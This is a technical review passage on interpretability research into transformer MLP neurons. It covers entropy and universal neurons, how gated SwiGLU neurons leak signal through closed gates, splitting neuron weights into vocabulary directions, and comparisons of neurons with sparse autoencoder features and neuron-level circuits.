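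The researchers tested one such neuron in layer 4 by removing its contribution to the input of a single head in layer 5. The head then attended less to the marker, and its output grew. Because they changed only what this head received, the effect can't have come through other parts of the model.

### How an entropy neuron works

The entropy of a prediction measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with very large output weights but almost no effect in the vocabulary projection. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron with large weights and no use would be surprising. The researchers proposed that this neuron acts through the normalisation that follows the last layer.

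We can show how this is possible by adding a third dimension to the earlier example with two tokens. "Sun" now has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0) and "umbrella" has (0, 1, 0), so neither uses the third dimension. We assume that normalisation only rescales every vector to a length of 10. If the stream holds (4, 3, 0), it becomes (8, 6, 0), and "sun" gets a probability of 88%. If a neuron first adds (0, 0, 12), the stream's length rises from 5 to 13. After rescaling, the stream is about (3.1, 2.3, 9.2), and "sun" gets only 68%. The neuron has made the model less confident without favouring either token, and its vocabulary projection is zero for both.

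Gurnee and colleagues fixed the real neuron's activation at different values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the factor by which normalisation divides the stream. They usually raised the entropy while leaving the correct token's rank mostly unchanged, but sometimes the entropy fell. Fixing the activation doesn't show what the neuron does at its normal values.

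Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism more directly. They set neurons in GPT-2 small to their average activation, once letting the normalisation factor change and once holding it at its original value. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference to the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. They also found that the unembedding matrix maps about 12 of the residual stream's 768 directions to almost zero, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions.

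The model uses at least one of these neurons on repeated text, where it tends to be very confident. When the researchers stopped that neuron from rising above its usual level during a repetition, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, slightly raising the loss on correct predictions but limiting it when the model is confidently wrong.

Normalisation accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions share most of their entropy neurons. These neurons therefore don't explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

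### When universal neurons appear in training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared the five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, or 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. They used 5 million tokens and this share of neurons counted as universal:

| Training steps | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.6 |
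|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The shares at 0.5 are higher than the 4.16% in the original study, perhaps because Nandan and colleagues compared the first model with one other at a time instead of averaging over four. At the first checkpoint, the share was 83% of its value at 300,000 steps. Most universal neurons had therefore formed before then, and a study of how they emerge would need checkpoints from the first quarter of training.

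More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the middle layers. Neurons may be even more stable than these figures indicate, because one whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as no longer universal. However, a neuron could stay universal while its role changes. Correlating each neuron with itself at an earlier checkpoint would test this directly.

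The researchers also set all the universal neurons to zero, which raised the loss and substantially changed the model's output probabilities. They report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons had minimal effect, and conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

This comparison is hard to accept as it stands. Non-universal neurons make up about 94% of the total, so the result would mean GPT-2 small works almost normally with only 6% of its MLP neurons. That would be a much more surprising finding than the one the paper emphasises. If the control group was really a smaller sample, the paper doesn't give its size or explain how the researchers chose it.

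The paper also does not describe matching the compared neurons for strength. Universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so setting one to zero may remove a larger vector from the residual stream than zeroing a typical neuron would. Some may also have effects far beyond their own position. GPT-2 medium has 105 universal neurons that respond to the opening marker, and if GPT-2 small has a similar group, removing it could disrupt the many attention heads that attend to that marker.

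Nandan and colleagues repeated the comparison within each layer, and universal neurons again had the larger effect, especially in the first layer. This fits the idea that early single-token neurons extend the embedding, because every later layer depends on the first layer's output. A fair test would compare equal numbers of neurons from the same layer, with similar weights and activations.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used a better control for group size. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", fixed a small set of entropy neurons at their average activation, then did the same with 100 random sets of equal size. In Phi-1.5, fixing the entropy neurons changed the model's answers more than fixing almost any of the random sets did. But about 9% of the random sets in Mistral 7B and about 7.5% in Pythia-1.4B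 had at least as large an effect as the entropy neurons.

The effects were also small. Among Phi-1.5's answers that had matched neither the prompt nor its own knowledge, 2.5% switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The random neurons were not matched to the tested neurons for activation strength.

### Neurons that affect rare tokens

*Emergent Specialization*, the study of rare-token neurons mentioned earlier, fixed each neuron in the last MLP layer at its average activation and measured the average absolute change in loss on rare tokens. "Rare" here covers the less frequent half of the vocabulary, limited to correctly spelled English words. Ranked by this effect, most of the influential neurons followed a power law, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The top 1.7% lay above the line, and the paper calls these rare-token neurons.

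*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), a second study by the same researchers, narrowed "rare" to tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency, after removing the very rarest because they behaved erratically. By this definition, about 1% of neurons stood out. When the researchers repeated the ranking for more common tokens, no group stood out, which they take as evidence that the neurons specialise in rare tokens.

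But this compares the shapes of two rankings, and the same neurons could be at the top of both. Entropy neurons are also in the last layer and change the probabilities of all tokens at once, so some of them may qualify as rare-token neurons. The "token frequency neurons" that Stolfo and colleagues found may also qualify, since they raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. Checking how far the groups overlap would show whether rare-token neurons are a separate kind.

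The evidence that these neurons act together is also mixed. The first study reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 between their activations, but its appendix gives correlations of at most 0.052. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract each neuron's average activation, so two neurons that are both usually active can look similar even if they vary independently. The group stood out in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, but the researchers didn't match individual neurons across training runs.

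### What the other neurons imply

Between 95% and 99% of neurons have no close counterpart in another training run. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubled the number of universal neurons in GPT-2 small, though almost nine in ten neurons still didn't meet it.

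A neuron that doesn't recur can still have a clear role in its own model. If the neuron for Go code in Pythia 1B had no counterpart in a second run, the evidence that it tracks Go in the first would be just as good. But the broader claim that models of this kind develop a Go neuron would fail. The second model might spread the same information over several neurons, which one-to-one matching can't detect.

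The models may also have learned different things. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the output probabilities of models from different training runs. The probabilities agreed more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. Neurons for uncommon subjects may therefore be less likely to recur than neurons for common words or grammar.

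Positional neurons are the best-supported finding from OPT and Pythia, because they also appear in GPT-2 and in the small models that Voita and colleagues trained. The precise arrangement of ten oscillatory neurons in OPT-125M is less certain, since it comes from one layer of one model. Repeating the training run would be feasible at that size but would take far more compute for OPT-66B. A practical alternative for the larger model is to train several smaller ones and check whether the same families of neurons appear in each.

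## Gated neurons in newer models: what they read and what they write

A neuron in OPT, GPT-2 or Pythia responds to one direction in the residual stream. In Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and most other recent models, a neuron responds to two, because the MLP layers use a gated activation function called SwiGLU. Gemma models use GeGLU, which works the same way with a slightly different curve. Gating changes what it means for a neuron to fire, and may also change what neurons typically do.

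### How a gated neuron works

A SwiGLU neuron has three weight vectors instead of two. It adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

to the residual stream, where x is the normalised stream. The first factor is the gate term, the second is the linear term, and the product of the two is the neuron's activation. The function Swish(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)) is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to zero when t is large and negative. In between it dips below zero, reaching −0.28 when t is about −1.3. The gate is open when w_gate · x is above zero and closed otherwise.

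Suppose that a neuron in the earlier two-token model has gate weights (1, 0), linear input weights (0, 1) and output weights (−2, 4):

| x | Gate term | Linear term | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | (−3.52, 7.05) |
| (2, −1) | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | (3.52, −7.05) |
| (−1, 1) | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 | (0.54, −1.08) |
| (−1, −1) | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 | (−0.54, 1.08) |

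In the second row, the gate is open but the activation is negative. The neuron therefore raises the logit of "sun" and lowers that of "umbrella", the reverse of what it does in the first row. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it.

In the third row, the gate is closed, but a weak signal with the opposite sign still gets through. This signal scales with the linear term, so if that term were 10 instead of 1, the activation would be −2.7, stronger than in the first row. Only a strongly negative gate input shuts the neuron off almost completely. At −10, the gate term is about −0.0005.

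### What "dead" and "fired" mean without exact zeros

A SwiGLU activation is exactly zero only if one of its two factors is zero. This almost never happens, so exact zeros can't be used to identify dead neurons the way they were in OPT.

Counting positive activations as firing doesn't work either. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that if we reverse the signs of both w_in and w_out, the neuron still adds the same vector to the stream on every input. But every activation changes sign, so a neuron that "fired" on 10% of tokens would now fire on 90%.

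Reversing those signs doesn't affect the gate, so researchers can count a neuron as firing when its gate is open, but this convention ignores the leak. For their visualisation tool, Gerstner and Schütze (*GLUScope*, 2026) instead recorded how often each of the four sign combinations occurred for every neuron in OLMo-7B, on about 20 million tokens. They also saved the texts with the strongest activations for each combination.

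Researchers who want to make models faster set a threshold instead. They skip neurons whose contribution on the current token is small, but disagree about which quantity to measure. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three earlier methods. CATS uses the size of the gate term, and COUNTDOWN uses the size of the linear term. TEAL uses the size of their product and the size of each coordinate of the layer's input.

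To find out how well the product could work, Liu and colleagues computed every activation exactly and kept only the largest 30%. In most of the models they tested, perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, rose by less than 3%. That corresponds to about 0.03 nats of loss. (This test saves no computation, because it calculates everything first. Their practical method estimates the ranking from a compressed copy of the weights, with a threshold calibrated separately for each layer.)

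The gate term alone seems to be a poorer guide to which activations can be skipped. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) applied CATS-style thresholds to ten gated models in *Closed Gates Leak*, skipping only 50% of activations raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.35 nats. The two studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is rough. But the difference is in the expected direction, because a neuron with a small gate term can still have a large activation if its linear term is large.

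*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's sparsity as the highest level it can reach without a meaningful loss of quality. This is useful for engineering, but it doesn't measure how many neurons are dead, meaning silent on every token. In a gated model at 70% sparsity, the 70% of neurons that can be skipped may differ from token to token, and every neuron may be needed on some tokens.

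Counting dead neurons in a gated model also requires a threshold, as in Dewulf and colleagues' work on newer models. One sensible option is to multiply each neuron's largest activation across a body of text by the length of w_out, which gives the size of the most the neuron adds to the stream, and apply the threshold to that product. The count depends on the threshold, so it isn't directly comparable with a count of exact zeros.

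### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 study classifies neurons by comparing what they read with what they write. It measures the cosine between weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The method uses only the weights and takes less than a minute per model. A cosine counts as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which gives six classes:

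| Cosine of w_in and w_out | w_gate also aligned with w_out, in either direction | w_gate not aligned with w_out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Gerstner and Schütze explain the classes using a direction in the residual stream that represents "review" as the next word. In the simplest enrichment neuron, all three weight vectors lie along this direction, and w_in and w_out point the same way, so the neuron adds more of "review" when it is already present in the stream. In a depletion neuron, w_out points the opposite way from w_in, so the neuron removes some of "review".

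In the conditional forms, the gate reads something else, such as whether the next word should be a verb. If a verb is expected, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the stream's component along the "review" direction, whether that component is positive (toward the word) or negative (away from it). A conditional depletion neuron weakens the component in both cases. If the stream points slightly away from a verb, the gate term is slightly negative, so the enrichment neuron weakens the component and the depletion neuron strengthens it.

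A proportional change neuron has the opposite arrangement. Its gate reads "review", and its linear input detects whether a verb is expected. When "review" is present, the neuron promotes "review" if a verb is expected and suppresses it if not. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that neither of its input vectors reads.

The boundaries between these classes are somewhat arbitrary. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore much larger than chance would typically produce, yet the scheme treats it as zero. One of the paper's example neurons, which promotes "these", counts as conditional because the cosine between its gate and output weights is −0.4992, while another, for "review", counts as unconditional at 0.5048.

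The two input weight vectors of a "conditional" neuron may also test for the same concept, so that neither is a separate condition. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so both can test for a concept represented by (1, 1). A neuron with these two input vectors has an open gate and a positive activation only in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, compared with half of the plane if both vectors were (1, 0). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and suggest that it explains why conditional neurons are so common. In OLMo-7B, both input vectors of a conditional enrichment neuron test whether "well" is coming. The neuron's strongest activation was on "Oh" in a text that continued with ", well".

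### Enrichment early, depletion late

Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they treat as representative, 25% of neurons write to a direction they also read, and the other 75% are orthogonal output neurons. More than 80% of the first group are conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, up to 50% of neurons write to a direction they read.

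Late layers have fewer such neurons, and those they have are more often proportional change or depletion neurons. All 12 models follow this broad pattern. The median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers.

The paper gives exact counts for OLMo-7B:

| Class | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
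| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.24% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.07% |

Only 847 of the model's 352,256 neurons are depletion neurons in the strict sense. The trend towards depletion in late layers is therefore mainly a modest change in the average neuron, and most neurons there don't meet the threshold for either kind of depletion.

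Some models also depart from the general pattern. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, but the layers that follow have almost none. In layer 9 of OLMo-1B, 17% of the neurons are conditional depletion neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early enrichment neurons add related information to a concept, as when the stream contains "Ireland" and a neuron adds "Dublin". The cosines fit this idea. They are usually well below 1, so most of these neurons write something related to what they read rather than a copy of it. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the output's squared length lies along the input direction. But the study included no ablations, and weights alone can't show whether the model uses the added information.

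### Whether OPT's token detectors are an exception

In OPT, most token detectors are in the early layers and write against the tokens that trigger them, whereas neurons in the early-middle layers of gated models mostly strengthen what they read. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models are organised quite differently from older ones, though they acknowledge that OPT's detectors may not meet their definition of depletion neurons.

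Token detectors are a tiny share of OPT-66B's neurons, while the cosine study covers every neuron in a model. If an equally small share of a Llama model's neurons suppressed their triggers, the median cosine would hardly change.

The measures differ too. Voita and colleagues used vocabulary projection, which ignores a neuron's input weights. A neuron can suppress its trigger by that measure and still count as an enrichment neuron. Suppose "sun" has the vector (1, 0, 0) for both embedding and unembedding, and the third dimension holds other information about the current word. A ReLU neuron has input weights (1, 0, 2), output weights (−1, 0, 2) and no bias. On "sun", its activation is 1, and it adds (−1, 0, 2), which removes "sun" from the stream. But the cosine between its weights is

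(−1 + 0 + 4) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6.

OLMo-7B has a neuron that acts much like OPT's detectors. Both of its input vectors respond to "YouTube", while its output strongly suppresses that token and promotes "views", "channels" and words that start with "subscrib". The scheme classifies it as an orthogonal output neuron. It is in layer 29 of 32, and Gerstner and Schütze say most of their extra examples came from a quick look at the weights. Still, it shows that a gated model can have a neuron that suppresses its trigger without appearing in the depletion count.

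Similar measurements on other ungated models suggest that gated and ungated models do differ. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons in GPT-2 with strongly negative cosines between their input and output weights are mostly in early layers. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the same cosine in layers from about one eighth to five eighths of the way through each network, and found a median of −0.10 in GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium and −0.36 in Pythia-160M. In the same range of layers in their ten gated models, between 53% and 91% of neurons had output weights that pointed along their linear input weights rather than against them.

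Gating may not be the cause of this difference, because the ungated models are also older, smaller and trained on different data. Training two otherwise identical models, one with gates and one without, would show whether it is. Calculating the cosines for the known detectors in OPT would take much less compute and would show whether they are depletion neurons.

### Closed gates that still pass a signal

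A neuron's weights also don't show whether its gate is usually positive or negative. One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B seems, from its weights, to remove "again" from the residual stream. But when its gate was closed, its strongest activations often came just before "again", for example on "once". The stream already favoured "again" there, so the gate input was slightly negative and the neuron added to "again" instead of removing it.

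In the GLUScope data, this combination of signs occurred on 17% of tokens. On 68%, the gate was open and the linear term had the opposite sign, and the strongest examples came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". The other two combinations had no obvious pattern. Someone who looked only at the largest activations overall would have missed the connection with "once again", because leaks are usually weaker than signals through an open gate.

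Enrichment neurons reverse in the same way, strengthening a direction when the gate is open and weakening it slightly when the gate is closed. Suppose w_in and w_out are both (1, 0) and the first coordinate of the normalised stream is 2. If the gate input is −1, the neuron adds −0.27 × 2 = −0.54 to that direction. Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's input–output cosine and how often its gate is open, so the neurons whose input and output directions are most aligned tend to have their gates closed most often.

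Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the combined effect of these small reversals in ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo models. At a typical token, 62% to 83% of the gates were closed. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they compared the next MLP layer's output with and without the first layer's contribution to its input. The part of the difference that lies along that contribution, which they call damping, shows how strongly the MLP layer opposes what it reads.

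Neurons with closed gates that write along their linear input weights accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping. The share can exceed 100% because similar neurons with open gates amplify the same contribution, which offsets some of the damping. The next MLP layer wrote against the random directions tested by 15% to 46% of their size on average, although it amplified between a fifth and a third of them.

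Much of the partial cancellation between neighbouring layers seems to be a general effect of the activation function, so it is weak evidence about which features a model rejects. Earlier work that observed the cancellation suggested that later layers selectively remove features that earlier layers add. If so, the MLP layer should damp the previous layer's contribution at the current token more than the previous layer's contribution from another token. It damped the contribution from another token at least as much.

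The researchers also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually removing the activation function's leak, so that a closed gate eventually passed nothing. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions rose from −0.184 to +0.021, while in a control run that kept the leak it ended at −0.170. The final loss was 0.165 nats higher than in the control run. In Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine rose from −0.222 to +0.148, and the loss was 0.341 nats higher.

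These results show that the leak causes the cancellation in those two models. They don't show that a model needs the leak, because the altered models had only about 118 million tokens to adapt to its removal. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained 51-million-parameter models from scratch, those with and without a leak reached almost the same loss (3.441 and 3.439). But large models trained with the leak depend on it. Removing it from the ten pretrained models without further training raised their loss to between 3.9 and 13.3 nats, which made them useless as language models.

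The effect may not extend to every recent model. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also examined gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that sends each token through only some of its MLP weights. Its layers did not damp the previous layer's contribution at all.

Other work suggests that negative gate values matter for particular neurons. *Weakening Neurons* (2026), by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, examines neurons whose output points against their linear input. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, it found that these neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025), by Kong, Ning and colleagues, studies a very small group of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. Especially in early layers, these neurons separate similar inputs, many involving syntactic tokens, by giving them very different negative values before the activation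 function. Treating every negative value as "not firing" would miss these differences.

### Splitting a neuron's weights into vocabulary directions

Gerstner and Schütze give each neuron one label, but a polysemantic neuron may need several descriptions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a single weight vector into "vocabulary channels", directions that each favour a small set of related tokens.

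The method relies on kurtosis, which measures how far a set of scores is dominated by a few extreme values. If z is a token's score in the vocabulary projection, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over all tokens,

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴.

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If a vector gives the same positive score to 10 tokens out of 1,000 and zero to the rest, the kurtosis is 98. Avrahamy and colleagues first checked that high kurtosis goes with a clear meaning. They took neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier work had linked to single concepts, and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than about 90% of the random neurons in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

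ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first term rewards a v that concentrates on few tokens, the second penalises moving away from the original neuron, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The search requires no text. After finding one channel, the method masks the tokens that stood out in it and repeats the search, 50 times per weight vector.

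Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote a description of each channel, and then 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel of the gate weights counted as faithful if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly. The researchers also scored completeness, which is how well the channels account for the neuron's whole range of activations:

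| Model and layer | Faithfulness | Random baseline | Completeness | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

All the scores are well above the baseline and also above those for directions taken from sparse autoencoders. But in Gemma, more than half of the channels failed the faithfulness test. The language model that wrote the descriptions was also given texts that strongly activated the channel, so the descriptions weren't based on weights alone.

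The researchers also removed one channel at a time from a neuron's weights. Removing a channel reduced the neuron's response to texts matching that channel and left its response to other texts largely intact. This is better evidence than the channel descriptions that a neuron combines several separable functions. When the researchers merged each neuron's channel descriptions into one, the merged description beat descriptions based on its top examples two to three times as often as it lost.

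Avrahamy and colleagues derive a neuron's input channels only from its gate weights, because the gate's activation is "mostly positive", which simplifies the analysis. This is true of large activations, since Swish never falls below −0.28. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that most gates are closed at a typical token in all ten of their gated models, including the same version of Llama. Even when the gate is open, the sign of the linear term determines whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the tokens in its output channels. Predicting a gated neuron's effect from its weights would therefore also require splitting w_in into channels and working out which channels of the two input vectors tend to be active together.

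## Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

ROTATE splits polysemantic neurons into meaningful parts one at a time. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features in all the activations at one place in a model at once. Researchers now disagree about whether SAE features are better units of analysis than the neurons themselves.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

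An SAE is a separate network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is a vector of activations from an MLP layer or the residual stream, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The list f contains the activations of the SAE's features and is usually much longer than x. The function σ, often a ReLU, keeps them from going below zero. Training minimises

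‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f),

where S penalises having many features active together. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

For example, suppose two gated neurons respond to three topics, and an SAE has learned three features: ReLU((2x₁ − x₂)/3), ReLU((2x₂ − x₁)/3) and ReLU(−(x₁ + x₂)/2).

| Topic of the text | Neuron activations x | SAE features f |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | (2, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
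| Cooking | (1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Tax law | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Both neurons are polysemantic, but each SAE feature responds to one topic. If the columns of W_dec are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1), the reconstruction is exact.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope of finding individual features in real models, where superposition may leave too few neurons for each feature to have its own. But SAEs require extra training and leave part of the model's activations unexplained. Their features are also a researcher's description of the model, while neurons are part of the model's computation.

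### Probes on SAE features

If SAE features match the concepts that a model uses, a probe should learn a concept from them more easily, especially when its training data is poor. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The results were negative, even though two of the researchers had helped create the SAEs used in the main experiments.

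They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, took the residual stream at the last token and passed it through an SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression probe on those. This difference-of-means selection had also worked well for neurons in Pythia. As baselines, they trained five ordinary classifiers directly on the residual stream, from logistic regression to a small neural network. They also replicated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

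Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would make SAEs look better than they are. The researchers therefore chose the method with the best score on separate validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together, and compared the test scores of the two choices.

| Condition | Training data | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 examples, balanced classes | Slightly lower average score |
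| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | Standard, but with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

Under standard conditions, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Validation scores are a poor guide to test scores when labels are noisy or the data is shifted, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings.

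One of the shifted datasets helps explain the poor results. An SAE feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) After the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase. SAE features, like neurons, can be narrower than their descriptions suggest.

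Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that read only the last token. But the baselines, unlike these SAE probes, could not use the rest of the text. After the researchers added a baseline that could also use every token, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

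SAE features did help to expose flaws in the datasets. In a dataset of texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT, a feature with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. However, the researchers could trace the same flaw with a logistic regression probe by running it over other text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

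Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE features against baselines that read the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so their results don't show that neurons are better than SAE features. An SAE computes its features from the same vector that the baselines read, so it can't add information, only make it easier to learn from. The researchers point out that even a model's true features might help a probe only a little. They cite one direct comparison, by Chaudhary and Geiger, in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts in GPT-2 small.

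### How many neurons a behaviour needs

A more direct test is to count how many units are needed to account for one behaviour. Researchers call these units and the connections between them a circuit. Most studies of detailed circuits have used SAE features or similar units, because researchers assumed that circuits of neurons would be too large or too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

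The researchers used pairs of sentence beginnings from four templates. In one pair, "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs per template, took the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

To test a circuit, they fixed some neurons at their average activations and measured m. Write m(all) for the intact model, m(none) for the model with every neuron fixed, m(C) for the model with only the circuit left free, and m(not C) for the model with only the circuit fixed. Then

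faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

completeness = (m(not C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)).

Suppose that m is 4.5 for the intact model and 0.5 with every neuron fixed. If m is 4.1 with only the circuit free, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If m is 0.9 with only the circuit fixed, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a lower completeness score is better. Both measures are necessary because a model may have two sets of neurons that can each produce the behaviour alone. Either set is faithful, but fixing only one leaves the behaviour intact, so neither set is complete.

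#### Activations instead of outputs

Earlier comparisons with SAEs treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the output matrix, as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, which are neurons in the sense used here. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They attribute the difference to the activations having a privileged basis, which the residual stream lacks. A single neuron's output vector can be non-zero in all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so a circuit made of output coordinates might need thousands of units to preserve that neuron's effect. Earlier comparisons may therefore have found poor results for "neurons" because they measured output coordinates instead of activations.

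#### Ranking neurons with RelP

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, too many to ablate one by one for every sentence. A faster estimate of a neuron's effect is the change in its activation between the two sentences of a pair, multiplied by the gradient of m with respect to that activation. But the gradient at one point can be misleading in a highly nonlinear model. The researchers used integrated gradients, a common remedy, averaging the gradient over ten steps between the two activations.

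RelP, or relevance patching, needs only one gradient calculation. It works on a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output for the current text but treats three quantities as constants: the attention pattern, the number that normalisation divides by, and the factor 1/(1 + e^(−t)) in the Swish function. A gated neuron's activation is then a constant times its gate input times its linear input. With a gate input of 2 and a linear input of 1, for example, it is

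0.88 × 2 × 1 = 1.76.

Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 1.76 for the gate input and 1.76 for the linear input, which add up to twice the neuron's activation. RelP halves both, so the credit that reaches earlier layers adds up to the neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues used the copy only to rank neurons and tested the circuits on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons (counted once for each token position where they matter) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features when found with RelP, but somewhat larger when found with integrated gradients. In Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using activations instead of outputs also made circuits far smaller, though the researchers describe neurons in these models only as approaching or competitive with SAEs.

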